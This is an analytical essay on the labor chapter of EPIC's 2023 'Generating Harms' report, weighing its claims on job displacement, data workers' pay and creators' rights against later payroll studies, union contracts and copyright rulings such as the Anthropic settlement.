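# Labor manipulation, theft and displacement in EPIC's "Generating Harms" report

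## What does EPIC's labor chapter claim?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, is a public interest research center in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy and civil liberties through advocacy, research and lawsuits. In May 2023 it published *Generating Harms: Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023), a report on the risks of AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. The report has eight contributors, and its chapter on work, "Labor Manipulation, Theft, and Displacement" (pages 44 to 52), has no individual byline.

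OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the report, and companies were hurrying to build similar tools into their products. EPIC took this speed as evidence that self-regulation had failed. In an interview that Hendrix (2023) published as *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, Ben Winters, who signed the report's introduction, said that much of the public discussion was about abstract future harms and that EPIC wanted to draw attention to harms that advocates had been documenting for years. EPIC labeled the report "version 1" and dated its evidence to May 15, 2023.

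### Two lists of harms

Most chapters of the report give background, then harms, examples and proposed remedies. EPIC took its names for the harms from two existing lists. Calli Schroeder, another author, told Hendrix that fixed categories would keep people from misunderstanding each other when they discuss what generative AI damages.

One list comes from the legal scholars Citron and Solove (2022), who wrote it with American courts in mind. Judges there often dismiss privacy lawsuits because the plaintiff cannot show a harm that the law recognizes, so plaintiffs plead trivial ones, such as a drained phone battery. Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. They define psychological harm as emotional distress or a disturbance of someone's peace, and autonomy harm as restricting, undermining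 or unduly influencing people's choices. One of the six subtypes of autonomy harm is manipulation, which they define as undue influence over a person's behavior or decisions. They add that people know when they are being coerced but may never notice that they are being manipulated.

EPIC credits the other list to Joy Buolamwini, whose work on biased software grew out of her trouble with face detection systems as a master's student at MIT. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, she and Timnit Gebru demonstrated bias in 2018 in programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The list consists of loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. Social stigmatization includes loss of liberty, increased surveillance, the reinforcement of stereotypes and other injuries to dignity. A chart in the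 Future of Privacy Forum's *Unfairness By Algorithm* uses nearly the same headings for the harms of automated decisions, which suggests that such categories come from work on that subject.

Both lists grew out of disputes over personal data and over software used to judge individuals. The labor chapter fits their categories only loosely because it concerns wages and employment across a whole economy. EPIC acknowledged in the report that the lists might not cover every harm. Its sequel a year later, *Generating Harms* (2024), largely kept them but marked some harms that belonged to neither.

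### From market power to lower pay

EPIC opens the labor chapter by calling early 2023 headlines about generative AI taking people's jobs clickbait. It thought the technology would disrupt certain industries, but that it was too early to know how it would affect labor markets. EPIC repeats this caveat at least three more times in nine pages.

EPIC is more confident about who controls the technology. It argues that Apple, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ much of the AI research workforce and direct it toward commercial products. Training a large model takes more data, computing power and money than most other organizations have. A handful of companies can therefore create most of the jobs in the field and cut them when the economy weakens, and the tools they sell also change office work elsewhere. In the interview with Hendrix, Schroeder added that if nearly every expert works for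 one of about five companies, few can criticize the industry without worrying about their next job. Those experts include people who audit AI systems and study their ethics, so concentration could also weaken outside scrutiny.

EPIC reports that office workers were using the new tools to draft speeches and code, lawyers to draft contracts, and physicians to summarize patient visits. But JPMorgan, Citigroup and Verizon barred staff from using ChatGPT, and Samsung banned generative AI tools after employees uploaded sensitive data. EPIC also saw new jobs appearing, above all that of the "prompt engineer", who writes and refines the requests that people give to a chatbot. By 2024, Data & Society's *Generative AI and Labor* was already describing the excitement over prompt engineers as something that had lasted "for a time".

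EPIC bases its main argument on the distinction between automation, which uses technology to do work in place of a person, and augmentation, which uses it to help a person do the work. Generative AI can serve either purpose, but EPIC expects employers who want to cut costs and raise shareholder value to favor automation. Citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the report attributes a significant portion of the income inequality that has arisen since the 1980s to automation. It also quotes Acemoglu as saying that two decades of rapid automation in many rich countries led to stagnant wages, the disappearance of good jobs and a fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. EPIC concludes that if employers use generative AI in the same way, they will eliminate jobs, devalue the work that remains and widen inequality.

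The argument depends mostly on the step about employers, and EPIC gives no source for it where it appears. The closest support comes a page later, from a 2022 White House report that found much AI development and adoption aimed at automating work. The historical step is an analogy, since Acemoglu and Restrepo studied technologies that came before ChatGPT. To its credit, EPIC also cites contrary research, including studies in which AI creates openings in high-skilled jobs and makes workers more productive. It also quotes OpenAI and Goldman Sachs estimates of exposure, meaning how much existing work AI could do or speed up, which are not forecasts of layoffs.

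The distinction between augmentation and automation does not reliably separate good outcomes for workers from bad ones. In EPIC's example of software engineering, an AI tool augments beginners by helping them learn to program. Yet EPIC expects experienced programmers to lose value as more people become able to compete with them, so helping one worker can lower another's pay without automating anybody's job. Data & Society makes a related objection to describing AI at work as only displacement or only augmentation.

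Schroeder told Hendrix in the interview that employers may trust generative AI too much and give it work that it does worse than the people it replaces, a risk the chapter barely mentions. The failings might become clear only after the jobs were gone. If she is right, evidence that the tools are mediocre does not mean that workers' jobs are safe. Schroeder was also struck that the threatened jobs included specialized ones, such as law and journalism, although she thought the talk of lawyers losing all their work was overblown.

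EPIC ends this part of the argument with a 2021 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labor would "fall toward zero" once powerful AI joined the workforce, that goods and services would become cheaper, and that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt. EPIC interprets this as the head of the leading AI company foreseeing a future in which AI speeds up inequality. EPIC quotes Altman's condition about policy but leaves it out of this interpretation, which makes his prediction sound more fatalistic than it was.

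### Data workers and the Sama case

EPIC also argues that the profits of generative AI don't reach many of the people whose work went into the models. These include data workers, who label, rate or filter training data, often in poorer countries and for low wages, and artists and writers whose online work became training data without their agreement. EPIC compares the supply chain to colonialism, with companies in rich countries taking the gains, and contrasts these workers' position with OpenAI's projected revenue of $1 billion by 2024. As signs of resistance, it cites a recent vote to unionize by more than 150 content moderators and data workers in Africa, and the Hollywood screenwriters' strike then under way, which was partly over AI.

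The chapter's most detailed example is Sama, a San Francisco firm that hires people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. The case comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine article published that January and based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four Sama employees. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from text gathered across the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a second AI system that could recognize such text, block it before a user saw it, and help remove it from future training data. Such a system learns from examples that people have to read and label.

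Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, torture and murder in detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya, split into three teams, read and labeled them for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading one passage, and said, "That was torture." Sama canceled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

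EPIC's retelling matches this outline but simplifies the original in important ways. It gives the workers' hourly wage but omits the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid Sama, which was six to nine times what the workers took home and is the article's most useful figure for an argument about who profits. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. EPIC also describes the workers in general as mentally scarred, whereas Perrigo heard this from the four workers interviewed, all of whom said it. Sama disputed parts of their account, including how many passages they had to read in a shift and whether they could see a counselor alone. Winters told Hendrix that "hundreds and hundreds" of underpaid workers had created the tool, far more than the three dozen or so on this project.

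EPIC attributes the end of Sama's contract with OpenAI to the traumatic nature of the work, and Perrigo does say that this led Sama to withdraw. But Sama pointed to a separate pilot project in which, it said, OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Managers gave employees another explanation, bad publicity over Sama's moderation work for Facebook. After the cancellation, most of the workers moved to other work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. Employees told the company that the labeling had been a way to provide for their families. None of this weakens EPIC's complaint about pay and conditions, but it does mean that ending harmful work can leave workers poorer unless someone replaces the income.

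### The title and the text

The chapter's heading names labor manipulation, theft and displacement, but most of the chapter is about displacement. The words "manipulation" and "theft" do not appear in its body.

EPIC's chapter gives no example of labor manipulation in Citron and Solove's sense, such as employers using AI to influence workers' decisions without their knowledge. The closest the report comes is one line in the appendix, under "Labor Disputes", where EPIC writes that film studios had threatened to replace striking writers with generative AI and so undermined negotiations. Such a threat is open pressure, closer to coercion than to manipulation as Citron and Solove use the words. EPIC (2023) again listed "labor manipulation" among the harms of generative AI in its announcement of the report, and again did not explain it.

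The labor chapter says a little more about theft. In a short passage on power and profit, EPIC mentions people who involuntarily contributed online content to the models, and the "unpaid labor of artists and content creators". It adds that the striking screenwriters objected to studios using their scripts to train AI. The chapter says nothing else about creators, whom EPIC covers more fully in a separate chapter on intellectual property (pages 33 to 39). There, Fergusson and colleagues quote an open letter that calls the scraping of copyrighted images "the greatest art heist in history". They also warn that creators will lose commissions as cheap imitations multiply, which is as much a labor harm as anything in the labor chapter. The May announcement likewise used the word "theft" for intellectual property and listed labor separately.

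The chapter also omits worker surveillance, which summaries of the category sometimes include. The topic would fit under "increased surveillance", an item on the list EPIC credits to Buolamwini, but EPIC covered it in other publications. Three weeks after releasing the report, EPIC argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), sent to the White House, that constant monitoring helps employers deny workers their breaks and their right to organize. EPIC's *Worker Privacy* page covers monitoring software, automated decisions about hiring and firing, and a project begun in February 2026 on surveillance that disrupts union organizing.

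The chapter's formal list of harms is narrower still, with only two entries. Under economic loss and lost opportunity, EPIC warns that companies may replace workers with generative AI on a global scale. Under autonomy and lost opportunity, it warns that people who specialized in an affected industry may have to start again elsewhere, with their training and experience "wasted". This stretches Citron and Solove's idea of autonomy, which concerns interference with people's choices, to cover having fewer careers to choose from.

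The list omits psychological harm, even though the Sama example directly below it is mostly about such harm. EPIC does use this category in the intellectual property chapter, for the sadness and anger of artists whose work AI systems have copied. The list's two entries also omit the pay of data workers and the use of creators' work without consent. They cover workers in poorer countries only indirectly, where EPIC notes that generative AI may also take over jobs that companies now outsource abroad.

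## Have its warnings about jobs and pay held up?

EPIC supports its warning about job losses with figures from OpenAI, Goldman Sachs and the careers website ResumeBuilder, none of which is a count of lost jobs. Researchers have since gathered better evidence, much of it from payroll records. So far it points to fewer openings for young people in certain occupations, not to mass layoffs, and it gives little support to EPIC's warning about pay.

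### What the exposure figures mean

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that EPIC quotes, estimated how much American work could be sped up by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A task counted as exposed if access to such a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The tasks came from O*NET, a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately judged whether a chatbot alone could save that much time, whether that would require more software built around the model, or whether neither would help enough.

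EPIC quotes the finding that 80% of workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and 19% could see at least half affected. In both figures, a task that a chatbot could speed up only with extra software counts as half a task. For example, if a chatbot could speed up one of an occupation's ten equally important tasks by itself and four more with extra software, the occupation's exposure would be 1 + (4 × 0.5) = 3 tasks out of ten, or 30%.

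The results depend heavily on how tasks that need extra software are weighted. When the human raters' scores covered only what a chatbot could do alone, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed. The share rose to as much as 49% when tasks that needed extra software counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the raters knew the models better than they knew the occupations. The method also gave barbers fairly high exposure.

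These numbers are estimates of what generative AI might do, though EPIC introduces them as research showing that it "does impact job-related tasks". Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how soon anyone would adopt the technology, and they did not separate augmentation from automation, a distinction EPIC's argument depends on.

Suppose a worker spends four hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI does in half the time. AI then saves two hours, or 5% of the week. A team of 20 such workers would save 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job. The employer could cut a job, shorten the working week, or keep all 20 people and produce about 5% more, if customers will buy it. The time saved is the same in each case, so nobody can predict from exposure to AI alone whether a job will be cut.

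The Goldman Sachs figure also needs careful reading. In a March 2023 report, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues judged that generative AI could perform 13 of the 39 types of work activity in O*NET, up to a moderate level of difficulty, and excluded jobs that are mostly physical or outdoors. On that basis, they estimated that AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States, with the highest shares in administrative work (46%) and law (44%). They extended the estimate to other countries and arrived at 18% of the world's work, or "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs".

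EPIC wrote that generative AI could affect as many as 300 million jobs, dropping the word "equivalent" from Goldman's estimate. In that estimate, four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one job, even if all four stay employed. AI could therefore do part of the work of far more than 300 million people, but probably far fewer could lose their jobs to it. For illustration, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace jobs with at least half of their work exposed and complement those with 10% to 49%. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7% of US jobs, complement 63% and barely affect the other 30%. EPIC reported the estimate that a quarter of all work is exposed, but not the 7% estimate for jobs replaced.

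Goldman Sachs has since moved from estimating how many jobs are exposed to AI to forecasting how many it will displace. Fortune (2026) reported in January the bank's estimate that AI would displace 6% to 7% of US jobs over the period in which companies adopt it. Later that year Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics team, said on a Goldman Sachs podcast that the figure was 9%, or 15 million workers, over ten years. The estimate rose partly because the bank changed its method. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, the bank used to look at the number of unemployed people and now looks at the number of workers moving out of existing jobs, many of whom find another. Briggs expects new jobs to absorb the displaced workers eventually, and unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year.

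### ResumeBuilder and BuzzFeed

EPIC's most alarming number is that 48% of companies "have replaced workers with ChatGPT". This misreports a February 2023 ResumeBuilder survey of 1,000 US business leaders. The 48% covers only companies that were already using ChatGPT, as Williams (2023) wrote that month. About half of the surveyed companies were using it, so the correct share of the whole survey is about 24%. ResumeBuilder stated the result both ways, which may explain EPIC's error.

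The footnote also refers back to the wrong survey, one that ResumeBuilder ran in April about hiring people with ChatGPT experience. Fergusson and colleagues overstate the April result too, writing that nine in ten surveyed companies were looking for such workers. The survey's title, in their own footnote, limits this to companies "that are currently hiring".

Even the 24% figure is a poor guide to American companies in general. ResumeBuilder surveyed an online convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and by Williams's account they all came from companies that used ChatGPT or planned to. That is hard to reconcile with the results EPIC quotes, in which half of the companies used it and 30% planned to, leaving a fifth unaccounted for. Fortune (2023) reported in March that 85% of the respondents to a ResumeBuilder survey on ChatGPT were under 44. The February survey also took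 place less than three months after ChatGPT's public release, and it counted companies equally no matter how many people they had replaced.

EPIC's other example is BuzzFeed, which said in January 2023 that it would use ChatGPT to make quizzes and personalized content, while its newsroom remained focused on human journalism. By late April it had closed its news division as part of a 15% cut in its workforce. The statement about the newsroom did not protect its journalists, but these events do not show that AI caused the cuts. BuzzFeed had announced AI for quizzes, and elsewhere in the report EPIC describes the company's AI-written articles as travel guides meant to attract search traffic, which is not the work of a news division. Establishing a cause would require evidence that AI took over the dismissed staff's work, or a comparison with similar publishers that did not use AI.

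### Automation and wages before ChatGPT

EPIC has stronger evidence for its claim about the past. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among workers who specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. EPIC's phrase "a significant portion" if anything understates this share.

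The method depends on a measure called task displacement, which Acemoglu and Restrepo define in the article's supplement. For each industry, they multiply three numbers: the share of a group's wages that comes from the industry, the group's concentration in routine jobs there relative to the industry average, and the percentage fall in the industry's labor share (either the whole fall or the part they attribute to automation). They then add up the results for all industries. If a group earns half its wages in an industry where automation reduced the labor share by 20%, and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs there as the industry average, that industry contributes 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% = 15%. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) also trace the indirect effects as tasks move between groups and industries grow or shrink, and explain how large changes in wage inequality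 can accompany modest gains in productivity.

Their result is about wages, whereas "income inequality", the term EPIC uses, also includes investment income. It is also about relative wages, and a group can fall behind without taking a pay cut. Generative AI may not affect the same people. Eloundou and colleagues found higher exposure in better-paid occupations, and a negative correlation between their measure and older measures of robot use and routine manual work. Generative AI might therefore harm some of the workers who benefited from earlier automation. That could narrow pay gaps between workers even while it destroyed jobs, a possibility EPIC does not discuss.

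### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on employment since 2023 comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into fifths.

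They found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

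The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. They did not part with young workers in those jobs more often than with other young workers. This fits EPIC's warning about wasted training better than its warning about replaced employees, but EPIC was thinking of people with experience in a field, and the people missing out here are mostly starting their careers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the distinction between automation and augmentation, using data published by Anthropic on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automating use. Complementary use had no such association, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher. These findings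 are good evidence for EPIC's view that the effect on jobs depends on how people use the technology. The study did not test EPIC's further claim that employers who want to cut costs will choose automation.

It is less certain whether AI caused the gap. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A general slump in graduate hiring could produce that result. But AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

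Caution is also warranted because some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the employment gap is smaller in national surveys. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. By November 2022, exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later fall is more than a correction of pandemic-era changes. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

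### Pay and programmers

EPIC expected automation to lower pay as well as employment, but there is little sign so far of lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of people they employ rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found rising earnings and little or no change in unemployment in more exposed occupations. It also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed workers in 11 occupations and found higher productivity but no significant effect on earnings or hours. In July 2025, Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had found little statistically significant difference in wage growth or layoffs between exposed industries and others.

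These results don't fully refute EPIC's concern. If employers stop hiring beginners, who earn less, average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise. Comparisons between occupations also miss anything that affects all of them at once, such as a fall in labor's share of income across the economy. The Danish workers became more productive without earning more, which is compatible with EPIC's complaint that workers do not share in the gains, though the gains may have been too small to show up in pay.

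EPIC singled out programmers, writing that many start-ups were using GPT-4 to spend less on them. It cited one news article from March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. In exposed occupations generally, the payroll records show nearly the reverse of the pattern EPIC expected. Employment fell for beginners but not for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes more easily for textbook knowledge than for knowledge gained through years of practice.

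On the Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT said that whether AI lowers pay depends on which part of a job it takes over. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and pay fell. Spell checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders, who earned more. EPIC assumed that AI would affect programmers as satellite navigation affected taxi drivers. The payroll evidence on work exposed to AI, with fewer beginners and no general fall in base pay, looks a little more like proofreading.

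Programming is probably among the first occupations AI has affected. On the same podcast, Acemoglu called it an exception to his general view that companies lack reliable AI applications, because the models already write code well and programmers know how to check it. Briggs estimated that AI was reducing US job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month across technology, management consulting, graphic design and similar fields. However, EPIC's claim was about pay, and employment figures can't establish what has happened to programmers' pay.

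### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they cover different people. The Danish survey covered people who had jobs, so it would miss beginners whom employers never hired. Occupation-wide averages can hide beginners too, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. In unemployment figures, statisticians usually classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never found a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. Timing may also matter, because the gap in the ADP records was smaller in 2025.

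Even studies of the same outcome conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* describes work by Dominski and Lee, who matched AI exposure scores to a national household survey and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours where exposure had risen. No study design is obviously better than the others. Researchers can compare exposed occupations with others, but those occupations also differ in education and much else. They can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but how well a firm is doing may affect whether it adopts AI.

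Skeptics can reasonably conclude that EPIC's alarm was premature. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed occupations was still higher than before, and the gap among young workers shrank by half after accounting for education. Someone closer to EPIC's view can reply that the gap has kept growing and that it appears where people use AI to automate. Skeptics have the most trouble explaining that last pattern, because a slump in graduate hiring would not obviously affect those occupations more than others. They have the better case on pay, which had not fallen behind in the most exposed occupations.

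Acemoglu, the economist on whom EPIC relies most, takes a position between the two. He told the Goldman Sachs podcast that he expected some net job losses within five years, but less than 2% to 4%. He named customer service and back-office work as the most vulnerable, and said eight or nine million Americans do it. Over 10 to 15 years he expects bigger losses if companies keep neglecting tools that complement workers, which is close to the argument EPIC took from him in 2023.

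## What did EPIC recommend, and what has been done?

EPIC ends the labor chapter with eleven proposals in three groups, and in nine of them it asks only companies to act. The largest known payment to creators since the report was published came from a lawsuit over pirated books, a kind of legal action the chapter does not discuss.

### Power, people and complementary AI

Fergusson and colleagues recommend redistributing power and profits. They argue that employers should raise wages to match the productivity workers gain from generative AI, and share profits with the people whose labor they benefit from instead of concentrating them among shareholders and top earners. They also argue that technology companies should give decision-making power to the people who develop and train the models, especially those in the Global South (the world's poorer countries).

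In its proposals on investing in people, EPIC wants employers to retrain workers whose jobs AI has changed, to train others for new jobs such as prompt engineer or AI auditor, and to keep staff instead of cutting costs by replacing them. It also wants companies and governments to help displaced workers find other jobs.

The last group of recommendations concerns complementary AI, meaning tools that augment work. EPIC asks employers to choose these tools and technology companies to develop them. This group also includes the only proposal addressed solely to policymakers, which is to regulate generative AI research and redirect it from mainly commercial uses toward uses in the public interest.

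EPIC gives no amounts, deadlines or ways to check whether a company has complied. This is a particular problem for the wage proposal. If a tool lets a worker produce 10% more, a matching raise is presumably 10%. But if competitors buy the same tool and prices fall by 9%, the employer's revenue hardly changes, leaving almost no new money for the raise.

On its own, the wage proposal could encourage automation. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and produces ten units, so labor costs $4 per unit. An AI tool raises output to twelve units, and the employer raises the wage to $48. Labor still costs $4 per unit, so the employer saves nothing on wages by giving the worker the tool, while replacing the worker with AI would save the whole wage minus the cost of the AI. The wage proposal therefore needs to be paired with the proposal on keeping staff.

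EPIC sorts the recommendations at the end of the report into three lists: legislative and regulatory, administrative and enforcement, and "Private actor behavior". All eight labor recommendations are among the 17 on the private list. These eight omit the call for policymakers to redirect research and the request that employers adopt AI that augments work. Only one mentions governments, recommending that they and companies help displaced workers.

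EPIC also changed its profit-sharing proposal. In the chapter, it recommends that workplaces that gain from AI share profits with "those whose labor they benefit from", which would include their own staff. In the final list, it recommends that the money go to "those whose labor helped build the systems", which covers data workers and perhaps creators, but not office workers who only use the tool.

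EPIC makes one legislative recommendation for creators, which is that lawmakers should not exempt companies from liability for copyright infringement when they use images to train AI. The recommendation doesn't mention text, although the striking screenwriters had objected to studios training AI on their scripts.

### Why would employers agree?

EPIC argues that employers who want to cut costs are more likely to choose AI that automates work, yet it relies on those employers to choose differently of their own accord. This is the main weakness of its proposals, and an odd one, since EPIC declares self-regulation a failure on the report's second page. Elsewhere in the report, EPIC asks for laws on deceiving voters, personal data, audits of AI systems and antitrust enforcement. It could also have asked for laws requiring employers to give advance notice of layoffs caused by AI or to negotiate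 with workers before introducing it.

The best reply is that employers don't have to act out of goodwill if someone can put enough pressure on them. EPIC notes that workers are increasingly taking collective action over AI, and unions routinely negotiate over wages, profit sharing and job security. Some of EPIC's proposals would also be hard to write into a general law, since regulators would struggle to determine how much of a firm's productivity growth came from AI. EPIC thought it was too early to know how generative AI would affect employment, so a list of good practices was a defensible start. Its antitrust proposals might also help indirectly by giving AI specialists more employers to choose from.

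This reply is convincing for workers who already have bargaining power, but much less so for data workers at an outsourcing firm. The company that sells the model doesn't employ them and can replace them by changing suppliers. EPIC does not explain how these workers would get the decision-making power it wants for them.

### Writers, data workers and laid-off employees

Hollywood's screenwriters had that bargaining power. In its 2024 sequel, EPIC says plans to displace entertainment workers with AI led to major strikes by writers and actors. The writers' strike ended in September 2023 with a three-year contract between the Writers Guild of America and the studios. The contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or as source material, a practice that would have reduced human writers' credit and pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers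 if any material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could choose to use AI if the company agreed.

These terms come close to EPIC's preference for augmentation, and the writers won them by striking for almost five months. The contract did not settle the dispute over using guild members' scripts to train AI, but the guild reserved the right to argue that this use was prohibited.

The data workers and content moderators who voted to unionize in Nairobi in May 2023 had less leverage. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, had already sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in 2022. More than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 over the loss of their jobs. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims against it.

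These cases concern moderation for Facebook, not the labeling that Sama did for OpenAI, but the business arrangement is similar. A technology company pays a contractor that employs the workers, and can then say that it is not responsible for their treatment. The 2024 ruling makes that defense harder to use in Kenya, but it was about jurisdiction and awarded the moderators nothing.

In March 2025, New York State began asking employers who file the notices required before mass layoffs whether automation, including AI, contributed to the job losses. Their answers could eventually provide better evidence than surveys of business leaders, but the state depends on employers to answer candidly. Asking the question also does not retrain workers or prevent layoffs.

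### Training data in court

Creators have brought many more cases. Most of those in the United States depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider factors including whether the copy serves a new purpose ("transformative" use) and whether it harms the market for the original.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the training of its chatbot, Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use. He also found that Anthropic had violated their rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training.

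In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its AI harmed the market for their books. But he wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since AI could flood the market with competing works. EPIC had warned of much the same harm in 2023, saying that artists would lose commissions to cheap imitations.

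EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both judges ruled on the particular uses and evidence before them, so later cases will depend on their own facts. That May, the US Copyright Office had similarly reported that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

On September 29, 2026, a US appeals court ruled against the AI start-up Ross Intelligence in the first appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the tool partly on headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the public court opinions to deserve copyright,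 and that training on them was fair use because it did not republish them.

The court rejected both arguments. Its opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found the headnotes original because the editors had made enough choices about content and wording. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", because training was an intermediate step toward a product that competed with Westlaw.

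That reasoning may not extend to chatbots, because a general-purpose chatbot does not compete with any one novel as directly as Ross's tool competed with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. Still, copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

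Not all groups that represent authors welcome the ruling either. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the ruling does a disservice to fair use and that the court misapplied merger, the principle that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

The decision is limited as a remedy for the harms in EPIC's labor chapter, because copyright can protect creative work without protecting the person who did it. Thomson Reuters, an established company, won the case, and nothing in the ruling requires it to share what it recovers with the editors who wrote the headnotes. The start-up it defeated had gone out of business before the ruling.

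### What Anthropic paid for

The case against Anthropic produced much more money for authors. A trial over the pirated books was due to begin in December 2025, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that she called the settlement "meaningful relief" for authors and publishers.

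*Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the US writers' organization, reports that authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. The first installment is $2,203.56 per work, roughly 70% of the total, which implies a full payment of about $3,150. For trade and university press books, author and publisher split the money equally unless their contract provides otherwise. A typical author with a current publisher would receive about $1,100 at first and $1,570 in all. Self-published authors and others who own all the rights keep the full amount.

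The first payments are scheduled for the week of November 23, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final contribution, which the Authors Guild says is due within 30 days of the company's November stock market debut.

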